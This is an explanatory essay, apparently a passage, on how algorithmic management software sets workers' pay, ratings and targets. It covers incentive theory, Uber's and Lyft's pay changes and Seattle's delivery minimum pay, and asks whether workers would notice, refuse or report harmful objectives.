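# When software sets human incentives: the evidence on workers' judgment, compliance and dissent

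## How software sets pay, ratings and targets

Algorithmic management is the use of software, in place of managers, to assign, price, monitor or score work, or to discipline workers. It developed on platforms such as Uber, which match customers with drivers and couriers whom the companies mostly treat as self-employed, and it has since spread to warehouses, call centres, shops and banks. A company's objective is the outcome it built the system to increase, such as profit or completed deliveries. Software can rarely measure an objective directly, so it uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as a star rating or the number of items someone picks in an hour. The incentive system is the set of rules that tie a worker's pay, access to work or job security to what the software measures.

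If the objective behind the incentives is harmful, or the proxy used to measure it no longer tracks it, would workers notice, refuse to go along, and get anyone to listen? Would the answer change if an AI with its own aims, rather than a company, were behind the incentives? Almost all the evidence concerns companies' software, so we can apply it to the AI case only by argument. The mechanics come first because what workers can object to depends a good deal on what their screens show them.

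### One offer, from data to decision

When a driver waits near a station at six on a Friday evening, her phone sends the platform her location. The platform also has records of which offers she accepted, which she let lapse and what hours she works, along with data on who is opening the app nearby and how many other drivers are free.

From these records a statistical model estimates how many people will want a ride in the next few minutes, and how likely this driver is to accept this particular trip at various levels of pay. Then the software picks a price. In the simplest version, if the customer pays F and the driver would get w, the platform keeps F − w when she accepts and nothing when she refuses. A platform out for profit chooses the w that makes p(w) × (F − w) as large as possible, where p(w) is her estimated chance of accepting. Here is the calculation for a £12 fare and two drivers,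 with invented numbers:

| Pay offered | Driver A accepts | Platform's expected take | Driver B accepts | Platform's expected take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £6 | 40% | £2.40 | 75% | £4.50 |
| £7 | 70% | £3.50 | 85% | £4.25 |
| £8 | 85% | £3.40 | 90% | £3.60 |

Personalised pay means offering workers different amounts for similar work because software predicts what each will accept. For example, driver A might be offered £7 and driver B £6 for the same work because B has a record of taking low-paid trips. A real system would also consider other factors, such as the effect of keeping the customer waiting after a refusal. Critics call this algorithmic wage discrimination, a phrase that *The Game Behind the Gig Economy* (Bachmann, 2025) takes from Veena Dubal's study of ride-hail drivers. Customers' prices can vary too. *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (Consumer Reports, 2026) found that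 Uber and Lyft gave different consumers very different prices for the same rides.

The offer then appears on the driver's phone with a countdown of several seconds. She sees her own offer but not the other driver's. She can accept, decline or let the offer expire, and the platform records her response. If she declines, the platform offers the trip to someone else, perhaps at a higher price, and uses her refusal in its next estimate of p(w).

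When a driver turns down a trip, the system uses her refusal as information about price. The refusal is recorded the same way whether she thinks £6 is too little or thinks the job is dangerous, unless the app asks for a reason and somebody reads the answer.

Companies keep their formulas secret, and the best public information on how closely this sketch matches what platforms run comes from Dutch courts. In cases against Uber and Ola Cabs, the judges counted assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, computing "fraud probability scores" and some deactivations as automated decisions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. (Deactivation is the removal of a worker's access to a platform, the equivalent of dismissal.) Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*, which is about access to data despite its title, reports that the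 companies also kept "earnings profiles" of drivers and used them in allocating work and pay rates. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 the court ordered Uber to make €584,000 in penalty payments for not complying with an April ruling that required it to explain its automated decisions.

A newer case concerns pay itself. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the campaign group Worker Info Exchange International has sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries, and that the group puts the average loss of affected UK drivers at £5,300 a year since 2021. According to the group's own page, *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, Uber began replacing pay by time and distance with prices fixed before each trip in 2020, and made its UK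 commission variable in 2022. According to the court papers in *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the system sets each payment and allocates each ride without human intervention, and Uber trains self-learning algorithms on drivers' personal data. These claims all come from one side and fit the sketch above, but they do not establish that Uber estimates a separate p(w) for every driver. The effect of such systems on earnings is a question for the field evidence on pay.

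### A bonus, a threshold and a moving target

Besides paying per job, many platforms pay a bonus for completing a set number of jobs, say £90 for sixty trips by Sunday midnight. (The figures here are again made up.) The driver earns none of the £90 until she completes the sixtieth trip, so her incentive to take the next trip grows as she gets closer. After ten trips she has fifty to go, and spreading the £90 over them adds £1.80 to each. After fifty-five trips, spreading it over the last five adds £18 to each, so a £6 offer is worth £24 to her counting that share. On Sunday night she will take trips that she would have refused on Tuesday. The company that pays the bonus also controls the flow of offers she needs to earn it.

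Software can tailor bonuses as well as fares to individual drivers. Bachmann says Lyft offered one driver, Sarah Mason, more than $100 to come back after she had stayed off the app for a while, and notes that companies do not disclose how they calculate such offers. The same essay describes Uber sending drivers their next trip before the current one has ended. Bachmann compares all this to a casino, but the essay is an opinion piece, and a bonus for reaching a sixtieth trip would give even a cool-headed driver a financial reason to keep going.

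Ratings influence workers through the threat of losing access to the platform. Customers give one to five stars, the platform averages, say, the last hundred ratings, and a driver whose average falls below 4.60 loses access. A driver at 4.62 has 462 stars in total. If one angry passenger gives her a single star and it replaces an old five, she has 458, an average of 4.58, and she loses access or at least comes under review. The calculation doesn't distinguish a passenger who was angry about her driving from one who was angry about the traffic or the fare. A driver near the threshold therefore has an incentive to please every passenger, including one who wants her to speed. She also has an incentive to plead for five stars. This is a mild form of gaming, which means raising one's measured score without doing more of what the measure was meant to capture.

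Warehouse targets can rise without a manager raising them. A handheld scanner logs every item a picker takes off a shelf, so the software has an hourly rate for each person and can compute next week's target from this week's rates. For example, five pickers might manage 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 items an hour under a rule that sets the target at the average, which is 100. If the two slowest speed up to 100 to keep their jobs, the average rises to 106, and three people are now below it. If those three catch up, the average rises to 109.6, and further rounds push it towards 120, the speed of the fastest picker. If the rule used the median (the middle rate of the five) instead, the target would stay at 100 after the two slowest caught up. Whether the target keeps rising can therefore depend on a statistical choice that the pickers never see, although the median would also rise if the slowest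 picker left.

*From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026), a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes four steps through which data affects pay in ordinary salaried and hourly jobs. Timekeeping and monitoring tools first record clock-ins, breaks and performance flags, which HR and payroll systems then combine. Next, configured rules or models trigger an action, which can be an edit to recorded hours, an automatic deduction or a flag that makes someone ineligible for a bonus. Finally, the result appears in the worker's pay. The memo points out that regulators cannot tell from a payslip which data and threshold produced the total, and the same is true for workers.

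### Who chooses the goal, and who chooses the incentive

These systems differ in how much they leave for people to decide. In the most familiar arrangement, managers choose the goal and the software measures performance against it. For example, a call-centre manager offers a bonus for keeping calls under six minutes, and a program times the calls. Staff who think the target is making them cut off confused elderly callers still know that their manager set it.

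In other workplaces, software also sets the incentives. People still choose the objective, such as profit per trip, but the program sets the pay offers and bonuses and determines who gets them. Quite possibly nobody at the company has ever looked at the £6 that driver B received, and anyone she complains to can truthfully say they did not set it. The warehouse rule falls between the two, since a person wrote the rule but the number came from the data.

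Since 2026, a few AI agents have also hired and directed people. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act through tools such as email, payments and job sites. A human may have given the agent its goal, but the people it hires may never deal with a human.

The evidence covers these arrangements very unevenly. Economic theory applies to all of them, because its models need only someone who sets rewards and someone who responds. Studies of ratings, targets and electronic monitoring mostly concern goals that managers chose and software measured, as do the case reports of workers inside harmful systems. Field and natural experiments on pay are closer to cases where software chooses the incentives, though they often study changes to a rule that a person or a legislature wrote. Interviews and surveys cover both arrangements, and the workers who answer often cannot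 tell which one they are under. In laboratory experiments on obeying a machine, the machine gives the orders, but only for a short task that researchers designed and can stop. The handful of cases from 2026 are therefore the only direct evidence on AI employers.

### How common it is

Estimates of how many people work this way range from a few per cent to 90%, depending on the question. The highest come from employers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about fifteen kinds of tool. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures include firms whose only tool records working time. Only the tools that evaluate workers, by setting targets or by rewarding, sanctioning or ranking them,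 bear on incentives. The share of managers reporting at least one of these was 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan, but still close to 90% in the United States. More than three-quarters of the US managers reported ten or more of the fifteen kinds of tool.

Workers report much less. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) presents results from a survey in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre interviewed 70,316 people by telephone across all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Among employees, 24% have their shifts allocated automatically and 21% their tasks. About 13% are subject to automatic points or prizes, 12% are automatically ranked against colleagues, and 10% get automated instructions. Some 7% could lose shifts if their rating falls too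 low, 5% work at a pace set by a device, and 4% get work according to online customer ratings.

The two surveys' results differ mostly because they use different definitions. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues count monitoring separately, and they asked about things that automatic systems do with little or no human input. The surveys also differ in whether they count firms or workers. A firm that uses one tool in one department counts as an adopter in a survey of firms, even though most of its staff may truthfully answer no in a survey of workers.

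Two updates came out in October 2026. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from the EU's agency for working conditions, reports that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocates tasks to 18% and determines the working hours of 10%. The figures come from a 2024 survey with 36,644 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries. The figure for tasks is fairly close to the Joint Research Centre's, but the figure for hours is less than half as high, perhaps because some people in the Centre's telephone survey said a device allocates their shifts when a manager draws up the rota and sends it out through an app. The other update is a Eurobarometer poll of small and medium-sized companies. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% use AI or algorithmic management, and that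 36% of those, or about 15% of all the firms, use it to monitor performance or productivity. They described only 2% of decisions as fully automated.

None of these surveys counts the people who receive personalised pay. The Joint Research Centre and Eurofound figures also leave out the self-employed, including most of the drivers and couriers this account began with. The figures do show that the platforms' methods have reached regular jobs, though unevenly. The average EU employee is subject to about one of the eight practices the Joint Research Centre measured. The average is 1.6 for people whose only digital tool at work is a mobile device and 1.8 for contact-centre salespeople, though only 128 salespeople were in the sample. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that EU law has gaps in its coverage of such tools.

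### Noticing, refusing and reporting

Keeping independent judgment under such systems involves three capacities: noticing that an objective is harmful, refusing to serve it, and reporting it so that something changes. People can keep one of these without the others, so it is better to consider them separately.

For example, a woman might answer the cancellation line of a subscription company, where software scores her on the share of callers who keep their subscriptions. After a month, she might see that a good part of her score comes from elderly people who did not understand what they had agreed to keep paying for. The software shows her only a percentage, so she would have noticed this on her own.

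A call-centre worker who is expected to make cancelling difficult cannot refuse without risking her work. The system routes calls to her automatically and lowers her score when she lets a customer cancel easily, and workers with low scores lose shifts. She could override the software, meaning depart from what it recommends or requires, for one caller she feels especially sorry for, but she would lose her job if she did it for every caller. Reporting the problem wouldn't help either. Her supervisor sees the same percentage score and did not choose the target, the feedback form is for technical faults, and a colleague who wrote to head office got an automatic reply.

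She is invented, but parts of her position are common. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* found that 21% of EU employees had neither formal representation nor any meeting at work where they could express their views. Her managers may not be much better off. The OECD found that 28% of managers who use algorithmic management tools saw unclear accountability for wrong decisions as a problem in their workplace, and 27% reported trouble following the logic of the software's decisions.

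The capacities can fail in other combinations. A driver may turn down a harmful job only because it pays badly, so she avoids taking part in the harm without noticing it. A warehouse may have an excellent complaints procedure but a target so opaque that nobody knows there is something to complain about. So evidence that workers ignore an algorithm's recommendations, or grumble about it online, concerns one capacity and may not show whether the other two work.

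## What economic theory predicts

In the simplest economic model of work, people dislike effort and supply it only if they are paid. The model therefore leaves out the call-centre worker who acts out of sympathy for a caller. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the worker several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure, and assumes that people do a certain amount of good work for no extra pay. It then shows how raising the pay for measured results affects unpaid care.

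### Measured work and unmeasured care

Suppose a call-centre worker divides her effort between getting through calls, which software counts, and looking after the callers, which it doesn't. Call the first kind of effort a1 and the second a2. She earns b for each unit of a1. Nobody pays her for a2, but she values it at m per unit, because she likes helping people or would feel bad about hurrying them. Effort tires her, and the cost to her is

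½(a1² + a2²) + k·a1·a2

The squares mean that each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The constant k, between 0 and 1 for now, measures how much the two tasks get in each other's way. If k is 0.5, a morning of fast calls leaves her with less patience for a confused caller. (This compact version follows Bénabou and Tirole (2015), in *Bonus Culture*, a paper on performance pay in banking and other professions. The 1991 original is more general.)

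She picks a1 and a2 to make b·a1 + m·a2, minus the cost, as large as possible. One more unit of measured work costs her a1 + k·a2, so she keeps adding to it until a1 + k·a2 = b. By the same reasoning she adds care until a2 + k·a1 = m. Putting a2 = m − k·a1 into the first equation gives a1(1 − k²) = b − km, and therefore

a1 = (b − km)/(1 − k²)

a2 = (m − kb)/(1 − k²)

These formulas hold for interior solutions, meaning those where she does some of both. When a formula gives a negative number, she drops that task and sets the other equal to its reward. With k = 0.5 and m = 1, her choices are:

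| Pay per unit of measured work (b) | Measured effort (a1) | Care (a2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

A bonus of up to 0.5 has no effect, because fast calls would cut into care that she values more. (A real employer would require a minimum number of calls in return for the basic wage.) A larger bonus leads her to make fast calls and raises her total effort from 1 to 2, but she stops putting any effort into care. A manager looking at the software's count would see the increase in calls but not the loss of care.

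She values helping a caller equally in every row, since m is always 1. At b = 2 she does nothing to help because patience takes too much effort on top of the fast calls, not because she has overlooked anything. So the model predicts that incentives can cause harm among people whose judgment is intact, and a survey asking whether they care about customers would not reveal the problem.

The result depends on k being positive. If the tasks don't affect each other (k = 0), care stays at m whatever the bonus. If doing one makes the other easier (k < 0), the bonus increases care. With k = −0.5, for example, raising b from 0 to 1 raises care from 1.33 to 2. This is plausible for some jobs, such as driving, where a driver who learns the streets well finishes more trips and gives passengers a calmer ride.

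The employer can also restore care by measuring it well and paying for it. If the employer pays b = 2 for calls and another 0.75 per unit of care, care returns to 1 and measured effort is 1.5. It is hard, though, to find a measure that captures care itself and not something that accompanies it. Gitmez (2017), in *14.770-Fall 2017 Recitation 10 Notes*, written for an MIT course, models a single score that reflects both tasks unequally. Workers then put effort into each task in proportion to how strongly it affects the score. They may also put effort into raising the score alone. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed test answers to students to improve her own performance rating. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models contests in which AI has made this kind of effort easier, so contestants put too much effort into raising their scores and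 too little into the creative work that the organiser wants.

The more reliable an AI system is, the more an employer must pay to get people to check its output. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers reviewers who can submit an AI system's output unchanged, so their effort matters only when the AI has made an error. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of a careful check at £1, the check catches every error, and the employer pays only for correct answers. If the AI errs one time in ten, the payment for a correct answer must be at least £10 to make checking worthwhile. If it errs one time in a hundred, the payment must be at least £100.

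### What the employer wants

An employer who values care has a reason to keep the bonus for measured work low. Suppose a unit of measured work is worth B1 to the employer and a unit of care is worth B2, and the worker doesn't mind some risk in her pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus then reduces to b = B1 − k·B2, where k is the amount of care lost for each extra unit of measured work. If B1 and B2 are both 2 and k is 1/2, the best bonus is 1, and the worker splits her effort evenly. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best when work done without care is worthless and any bonus would draw all the worker's attention to the measured part. They use this result to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, even though customers dislike delays. A builder paid for speed would skimp on courtesy and detail.

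But if B2 is zero, which is the case that matters most here, the formula gives b = 2 and care falls to nothing. A subscription company may lose little when a confused pensioner goes on paying, so it can't tell from its profits that the bonus is too high. Competition can also push up bonuses at companies that do value care. In *Bonus Culture*, employers can't see which workers are more able, so they compete for them with steep performance pay, which less able workers find less attractive. Bénabou and Tirole show that bonuses for able workers then exceed the efficient level and unmeasured work suffers. A cap on bonuses can restore the balance, unless companies find a more wasteful way to attract the same people.

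The algebra would be the same for an AI employer, because the only facts it uses about the employer are what it values and what it can measure. An AI with a harmful aim would have B2 at zero or below. The model also treats m as fixed whoever is in charge, but people might well care more, or less, when they know that a machine set the target.

### Learning what each worker will accept

Everyone in the bonus model faces the same pay rule. Under personalised pay, the rule depends on each worker's reservation wage, the lowest pay she would accept for a job, which reflects her costs, her other options and how badly she needs money that week. Suppose one driver's reservation wage for a trip is £8 and another's is £12. A platform that wants both drivers but has to post one price must post £12, so the two trips cost it £24. If it knows both reservation wages, it can pay one driver £8 and the other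 £12, for a total of £20. The £4 it saves comes entirely from the first driver's pay.

*On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) describes this as price discrimination extended from consumers to workers. An employer that knew the least each worker would accept could pay that amount, just as a shop that knew the most each customer would pay could charge it.

The platform has to learn the lowest pay each driver will accept from the offers she takes or refuses, which gives a far-sighted driver a reason to refuse. Suppose one driver will do a trip for £8 and another needs £12, and there is one trip today and one next month. If the £8 driver accepts less than £12 today, the platform will learn her minimum and offer her £8 next month. If she refuses, it will assume she needs £12 and offer that. She gives next month's pay half the weight of today's because she may have quit by then, so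 the extra £4 is worth £2 to her now, and she won't accept less than £10 today. A driver who thinks only about today would accept £8. Kala (2025) finds that the Uber drivers who rejected the fewest offers lost the most when the company moved to algorithmic pay, which fits this kind of learning.

Platforms can also learn workers' habits. Allon, Cohen and Sinchaisri (2023), in *The Impact of Behavioral and Economic Drivers on Gig Economy Workers*, used records from a ride-hailing company and found that drivers respond to higher pay, work less as their earnings approach what looks like a personal target, and tend to keep going once they have been working for a while. In their simulations, incentives designed around these habits maintained the same driving capacity at 30% lower cost.

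In theory, personalised pay can help some workers. In the example above, suppose the passenger pays £14. Posting £12 leaves the platform £2 on each of two trips, while posting £8 leaves it £6 on the one trip that the first driver takes. The platform will therefore post £8, and the second driver will get no work. Personal offers would give her work without lowering the first driver's pay. Hämäläinen and Petrikaitė (2024), in *Prediction algorithms in matching platforms*, model a market in which employers compete for workers. They find that personalised wages help workers when the ratio of vacancies to workers is moderate, and hurt them when it is very low or very high. They suggest that occasional workers may gain while full-time platform workers lose.

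A moral objection raises a worker's reservation wage, the lowest pay she will accept, just as any other drawback of a job does. If a driver thinks a certain kind of job harms somebody, her minimum might rise from £8 to £15, and a platform that has detected this can send the job to a driver who minds less or needs the money more.

### When pay and monitoring change the motive

The models so far treat m as fixed. Theories of motivation crowding out hold that pay or monitoring can lower it by weakening people's own reasons for doing the job well. In *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?*, Frey (1993) argued that workers who have an unwritten understanding with their employer take closer monitoring as a sign of distrust and put in less effort. He expected this effect to outweigh the ordinary disciplining effect of monitoring where the relationship is personal, but not where it is abstract, as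 in a competitive market.

Frey's argument implies that the effect of monitoring by software depends on how personal the working relationship is. A courier who has never met anyone from the platform has little trust to lose, so tracking should mostly discipline her. Monitoring should damage motivation more in a shop where a scoring program comes between a manager and staff who have known each other for years. A worker's relationship with an AI employer would presumably count as impersonal, unless people came to treat the AI as somebody they know.

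Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, gave an explanation of why rewards can reduce motivation that doesn't depend on hurt feelings. The employer often knows something that the worker doesn't, such as how dull the task is or how likely she is to succeed at it. If employers offer larger rewards for unattractive tasks, a sensible worker takes a large reward as a sign that the task is unattractive. The reward still motivates her while it lasts, but she will be less willing to do similar work once it stops. In a classic experiment that Bénabou and Tirole cite, students paid to work on a puzzle played with it less in a later free period than unpaid students did.

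Bénabou and Tirole's argument holds only if the worker knows less than the employer and the employer is more inclined to offer rewards when the task is unattractive or the worker's ability is low. Otherwise, a reward may strengthen motivation. They expect the gap in knowledge to matter less in fairly standardised jobs. A warehouse picker, for example, probably knows after a week how boring the work is. Another of their models, which Gitmez summarises, may apply better to her. In that model, people do good partly to show themselves and others that they are decent, and a payment makes this less clear because they might be doing it for the money.

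Crowding out makes care fall further in the earlier example. If a bonus of 1 also lowers m from 1 to 0.8, care falls to 0.4 instead of 0.67. The two theories differ most clearly after the bonus ends, when care returns to 1 if m never changed but rises only to 0.8 if m stays at 0.8. A researcher who observes workers only during the bonus can't easily tell which theory is right.

### The case for measuring

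People aren't always kind when nobody is measuring what they do. If a2 is the effort a supervisor puts into arranging the best shifts for friends, and m is the satisfaction this brings, then in the same equations a bonus for measured results displaces favouritism. Monitoring can also deter theft by making it easier to catch, and a reliable stock record protects honest workers from suspicion. A written target, if the company lets workers see it, gives them something definite to object to, whereas a manager's hint is easy to deny.

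Only the shirking part of this case has direct experimental support. In *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, Herbst (2026) offered data-entry workers in an online labour market a choice between a piece rate (pay per unit of output) and an hourly wage set at random. Working for an hourly wage reduced output by 8.74% of the average. That loss is moderate but large enough to matter to an employer, and it comes from a job in which the employer can measure nearly everything that matters. The result is little evidence about nurses or drivers, and Herbst did not test for favouritism or theft.

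### Who stays

Sorting means that different people choose, or keep, different jobs. It can make workers seem to have changed their minds when only the makeup of the workforce has changed. Suppose 30 of 100 workers object to a harmful practice and refuse half the tasks that involve it, while the other 70 refuse a tenth. The overall refusal rate is 22%. If 20 of the objectors quit and nobody replaces them, the rate drops to 15%, although every remaining worker behaves as before.

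Herbst's experiment shows how to separate the two effects. After the workers had chosen, but before they started, he raised the pay of a random subset of those on hourly wages to the highest rate on offer. He could then compare people working for the same wage, some of whom had accepted a low offer and some only a high one. Any difference in output had to come from who they were. Each 10% increase in the hourly offer drew in a marginal worker whose productivity was higher by 1.9% of the average, so a low fixed wage attracted the less productive. Herbst studied sorting by productivity, but the logic extends to sorting by conscience. If a job pays £2 an hour more than the next best, someone who would give up £3 an hour to avoid the harm will leave, and someone who would give up only £1 will stay.

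Workers who object but have no better job to go to also stay, so an employer can't tell from its records which of the remaining workers object and which don't mind. People who leave can explain why. *Bonus Culture* quotes the 2012 resignation letter of Greg Smith, a Goldman Sachs executive director, who complained that the bank had lost the culture of "always doing right by our clients". Most couriers who stop opening an app don't give a reason.

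### Four predictions

Field studies can test four predictions that come out of these models.

1. Effort moves towards what the employer measures and pays for. Measured output should rise when its price does, among people who were already in the job. A rise that comes only from new recruits would point to sorting.

2. Unmeasured care falls when it competes with measured work. To see this, researchers need evidence of care that doesn't feed into anyone's pay, such as accident records or a later audit. If care rises with the bonus, the two tasks probably help each other.

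3. Monitoring can weaken people's own reasons for acting well. The telltale sign is care that stays low after the monitoring ends, and on Frey's account it should appear mostly where people know their boss. The word "can" makes this the hardest of the four to refute, since a workplace with no such effect may simply fall outside the conditions.

4. Objectors leave. People who quit should have had stronger objections, while they were still there, than the colleagues who stayed. Exit interviews are weak evidence for this, because people who have already quit have every reason to remember having had principles. Researchers would need to ask everyone early and then wait to see who goes.

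## Field experiments and natural experiments on pay

The prediction that effort moves towards whatever the employer pays for is the easiest of the four to test, because platforms log every offer, refusal and delivery. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign workers in their normal jobs to different conditions, such as different bonuses. In a natural experiment, they estimate the effect of a change they did not make, such as a new law or pay rule. The main studies of app-based pay cover drivers in Britain and Los Angeles and couriers in Seattle, Thailand and elsewhere in Asia. They measure whether, when and where people work, and which offers they accept. None was designed to study conscience, but the same records would show a courier turning down a harmful job.

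### Uber separates pay from fares

Ride-hailing apps used to deal with a shortage of drivers mainly through surge pricing, which raises fares where demand outruns supply. A driver on a fixed share of the fare earned proportionally more when it rose, and could work out her pay from the fare. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, review earlier research which found that dynamic pricing shortens waits, uses capacity better and benefits passengers. But a 2018 study of New York by Abel Brodeur and Kerry Nield, cited in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), used changes in the weather to show that dynamic pricing can reduce drivers' income.

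Binns and colleagues examined what happened in Britain after Uber stopped tying drivers' pay to passengers' fares. Uber used to keep a fixed share of each UK fare, first 20% and later 25%. Under the system it announced in London in February 2023, software sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately, so Uber's share varies from trip to trip. A year later, its chief executive told investors about "targeting of different trips to different drivers based on their preferences" or their behaviour, which comes close to describing personalised pay.

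For the audit, 258 drivers used their right under data protection law to get a copy of the data Uber held on them. The pooled records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Worker Info Exchange, the group behind the Amsterdam lawsuit, made the requests on the drivers' behalf, and drivers and organisers helped choose the audit's questions.

The drivers' hourly pay depends on whether waiting counts as work. Uber counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. A UK employment tribunal also counted time spent logged in and waiting, and the Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. With waiting included, average pay adjusted for inflation fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Without it, pay fell only from £37.01 to £35.91, so most of the loss came from longer waits between trips. These figures are before fuel,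 insurance and repairs. Of the 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

The audit found that drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more offers than other drivers. This doesn't refute the theory that a far-sighted driver has a reason to refuse low offers, since someone who receives better offers will naturally accept more of them.

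Binns and colleagues found that Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%. An Uber spokesman, responding to press reports of shares as high as 47%, said that such rates were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the company's share had been stable for years. The 25% average supports this, but an average over trips can stay the same while Uber takes more money. Suppose a driver does one trip for £10 and one for £30. At 25% of each, Uber gets £10. If it takes 10% of the cheap trip and 40% of the expensive one, the average share is still 25%, but Uber gets £13.

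The records show that Uber took a larger share of more expensive trips, more than half the fare on some, and lost money on others. Its share for the median driver rose to 29%. The amount Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. The hourly figures compare a period that includes the pandemic with 2023 and 2024, and skip a year for which the fare data are missing, so the new pricing may not account for all of the rise.

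Pay also seemed to become harder to predict. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each, and tested it on the next year's. They scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. By 2024 the new pattern had settled enough for a model trained on 2023 trips to score 0.89.

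Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' accumulated knowledge much less useful, but some of their results don't fit that conclusion well. A model trained on trips from 2019, long before the change, scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. If the new system had made the old patterns useless, that model should have failed too. Uber changed how it recorded fares and commissions in February 2022, which may explain part of the collapse to −54. The variation in Uber's share is firmer evidence of unpredictability than that score.

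These drivers' pay did fall, but the audit cannot show that the algorithm caused it, as Binns and colleagues acknowledge. They had no comparison group, and passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time. Drivers in their workshop complained of a recruitment drive, which would lengthen everyone's waits under any pay formula. The 258 drivers were also volunteers from a UK workforce of about 100,000, and people with a grievance are more likely to sign up with a campaign group. The "before" year may also include some of the change, because Worker Info Exchange International says that Uber made its commission variable in 2022.

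### Lyft shows drivers the split

In February 2024, Lyft instead guaranteed drivers at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after "external fees" such as insurance and taxes, and promised to make up any shortfall. Axios' *Lyft promises cash payments for some drivers* (2024) reported that drivers would also see how each payment was divided, where before they had seen what passengers paid only as a weekly total. The scheme began in large urban markets, and Lyft extended it nationwide in May (Lyft, 2024).

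Li and colleagues used the three months in between as a natural experiment. Lyft gave them records of about 47 million rides in Los Angeles, which had the scheme, and two neighbouring markets without it. Drivers joined the scheme as soon as they finished a trip in Los Angeles, and it then covered them everywhere. The researchers compared drivers who had joined with similar drivers who had not yet joined, and in some tests with the same drivers a year earlier.

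They estimate that the scheme raised weekly driving hours by between 8.6% and 33.3%. The low end is more believable because, in the comparison that gives 33.3%, drivers count as having joined from the week of their first trip in Los Angeles. By definition they were working that week, while some drivers in the comparison group were not. The 8.6% estimate compares the hours of 1,335 people who had driven only in Los Angeles before the scheme with their own hours in the same weeks of the previous year.

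The estimates for hourly earnings are higher still, at 18% to 81%, but they don't show that pay rose, because the data count a week without driving as a week with hourly earnings of zero. A driver who makes $30 an hour and goes from working every other week to every week doubles her average from $15 to $30 without any increase in pay. Drivers may also have shifted some of the extra hours from rival apps. In the researchers' preliminary results, drivers who worked for several platforms responded more strongly than those who worked only for Lyft.

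About 7,200 drivers had received more than 70% in every week before the change, so the guarantee would have paid them nothing. Their hours still rose by 31%, compared with 42% for everyone else, though both figures use the wider comparison and are probably too high. Li and colleagues read the small gap as a sign that transparency may have mattered more than the guarantee. They may be right, but drivers who had never needed the guarantee may still have liked having it.

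Drivers also used the information. The share of their trips that began in high-demand areas rose by 17%, and the share at peak hours by 7%. They cancelled slightly more of the trips they had accepted, and their passengers waited about 2% longer. The researchers call these "strategic responses" and see them as a possible cost to Lyft. From the driver's side, they look like sensible choices that people could make once they saw which work paid better.

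The guarantee lasted just over two years. Lyft's *An update for drivers* (2026) announced that from 1 May 2026 the company would cap its own fee at 30% of passenger payments each month, because drivers had found the breakdown of fees confusing. The new rule guarantees drivers less. Suppose a driver's passengers pay $1,000 in a month, of which $200 goes on external fees. Under the old rule she got at least 70% of the remaining $800, or $560. Under the new one Lyft may keep up to $300, which would leave her $500. The gap is somewhat smaller in practice because Lyft has moved card-processing charges into its own fee. Lyft says it keeps about 14% on average.

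### Seattle sets a minimum per task

Since January 2024, Seattle has required delivery apps to pay at least $5 a task or 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile, whichever is more. An, Garin and Kovak (2025), in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, compared couriers who worked in Seattle before the law with couriers elsewhere in Washington State. Their data came from Gridwise, an app that tracks earnings across platforms, and covered 2.8 million tasks by nearly 6,000 workers.

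Average base pay per task rose from $5.37 to $12.52, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers* (2026). Yet after the first month, regular couriers earned no more per month than before. Lower tips cancelled more than a third of the increase in base pay, partly because Uber Eats and Instacart stopped letting Seattle customers tip before delivery. The number of tasks each regular courier completed also fell by at least 20%. They spent as long on the apps as before, but the share of that time spent on paid jobs fell by 11 percentage points, and they waited about five minutes longer between tasks.

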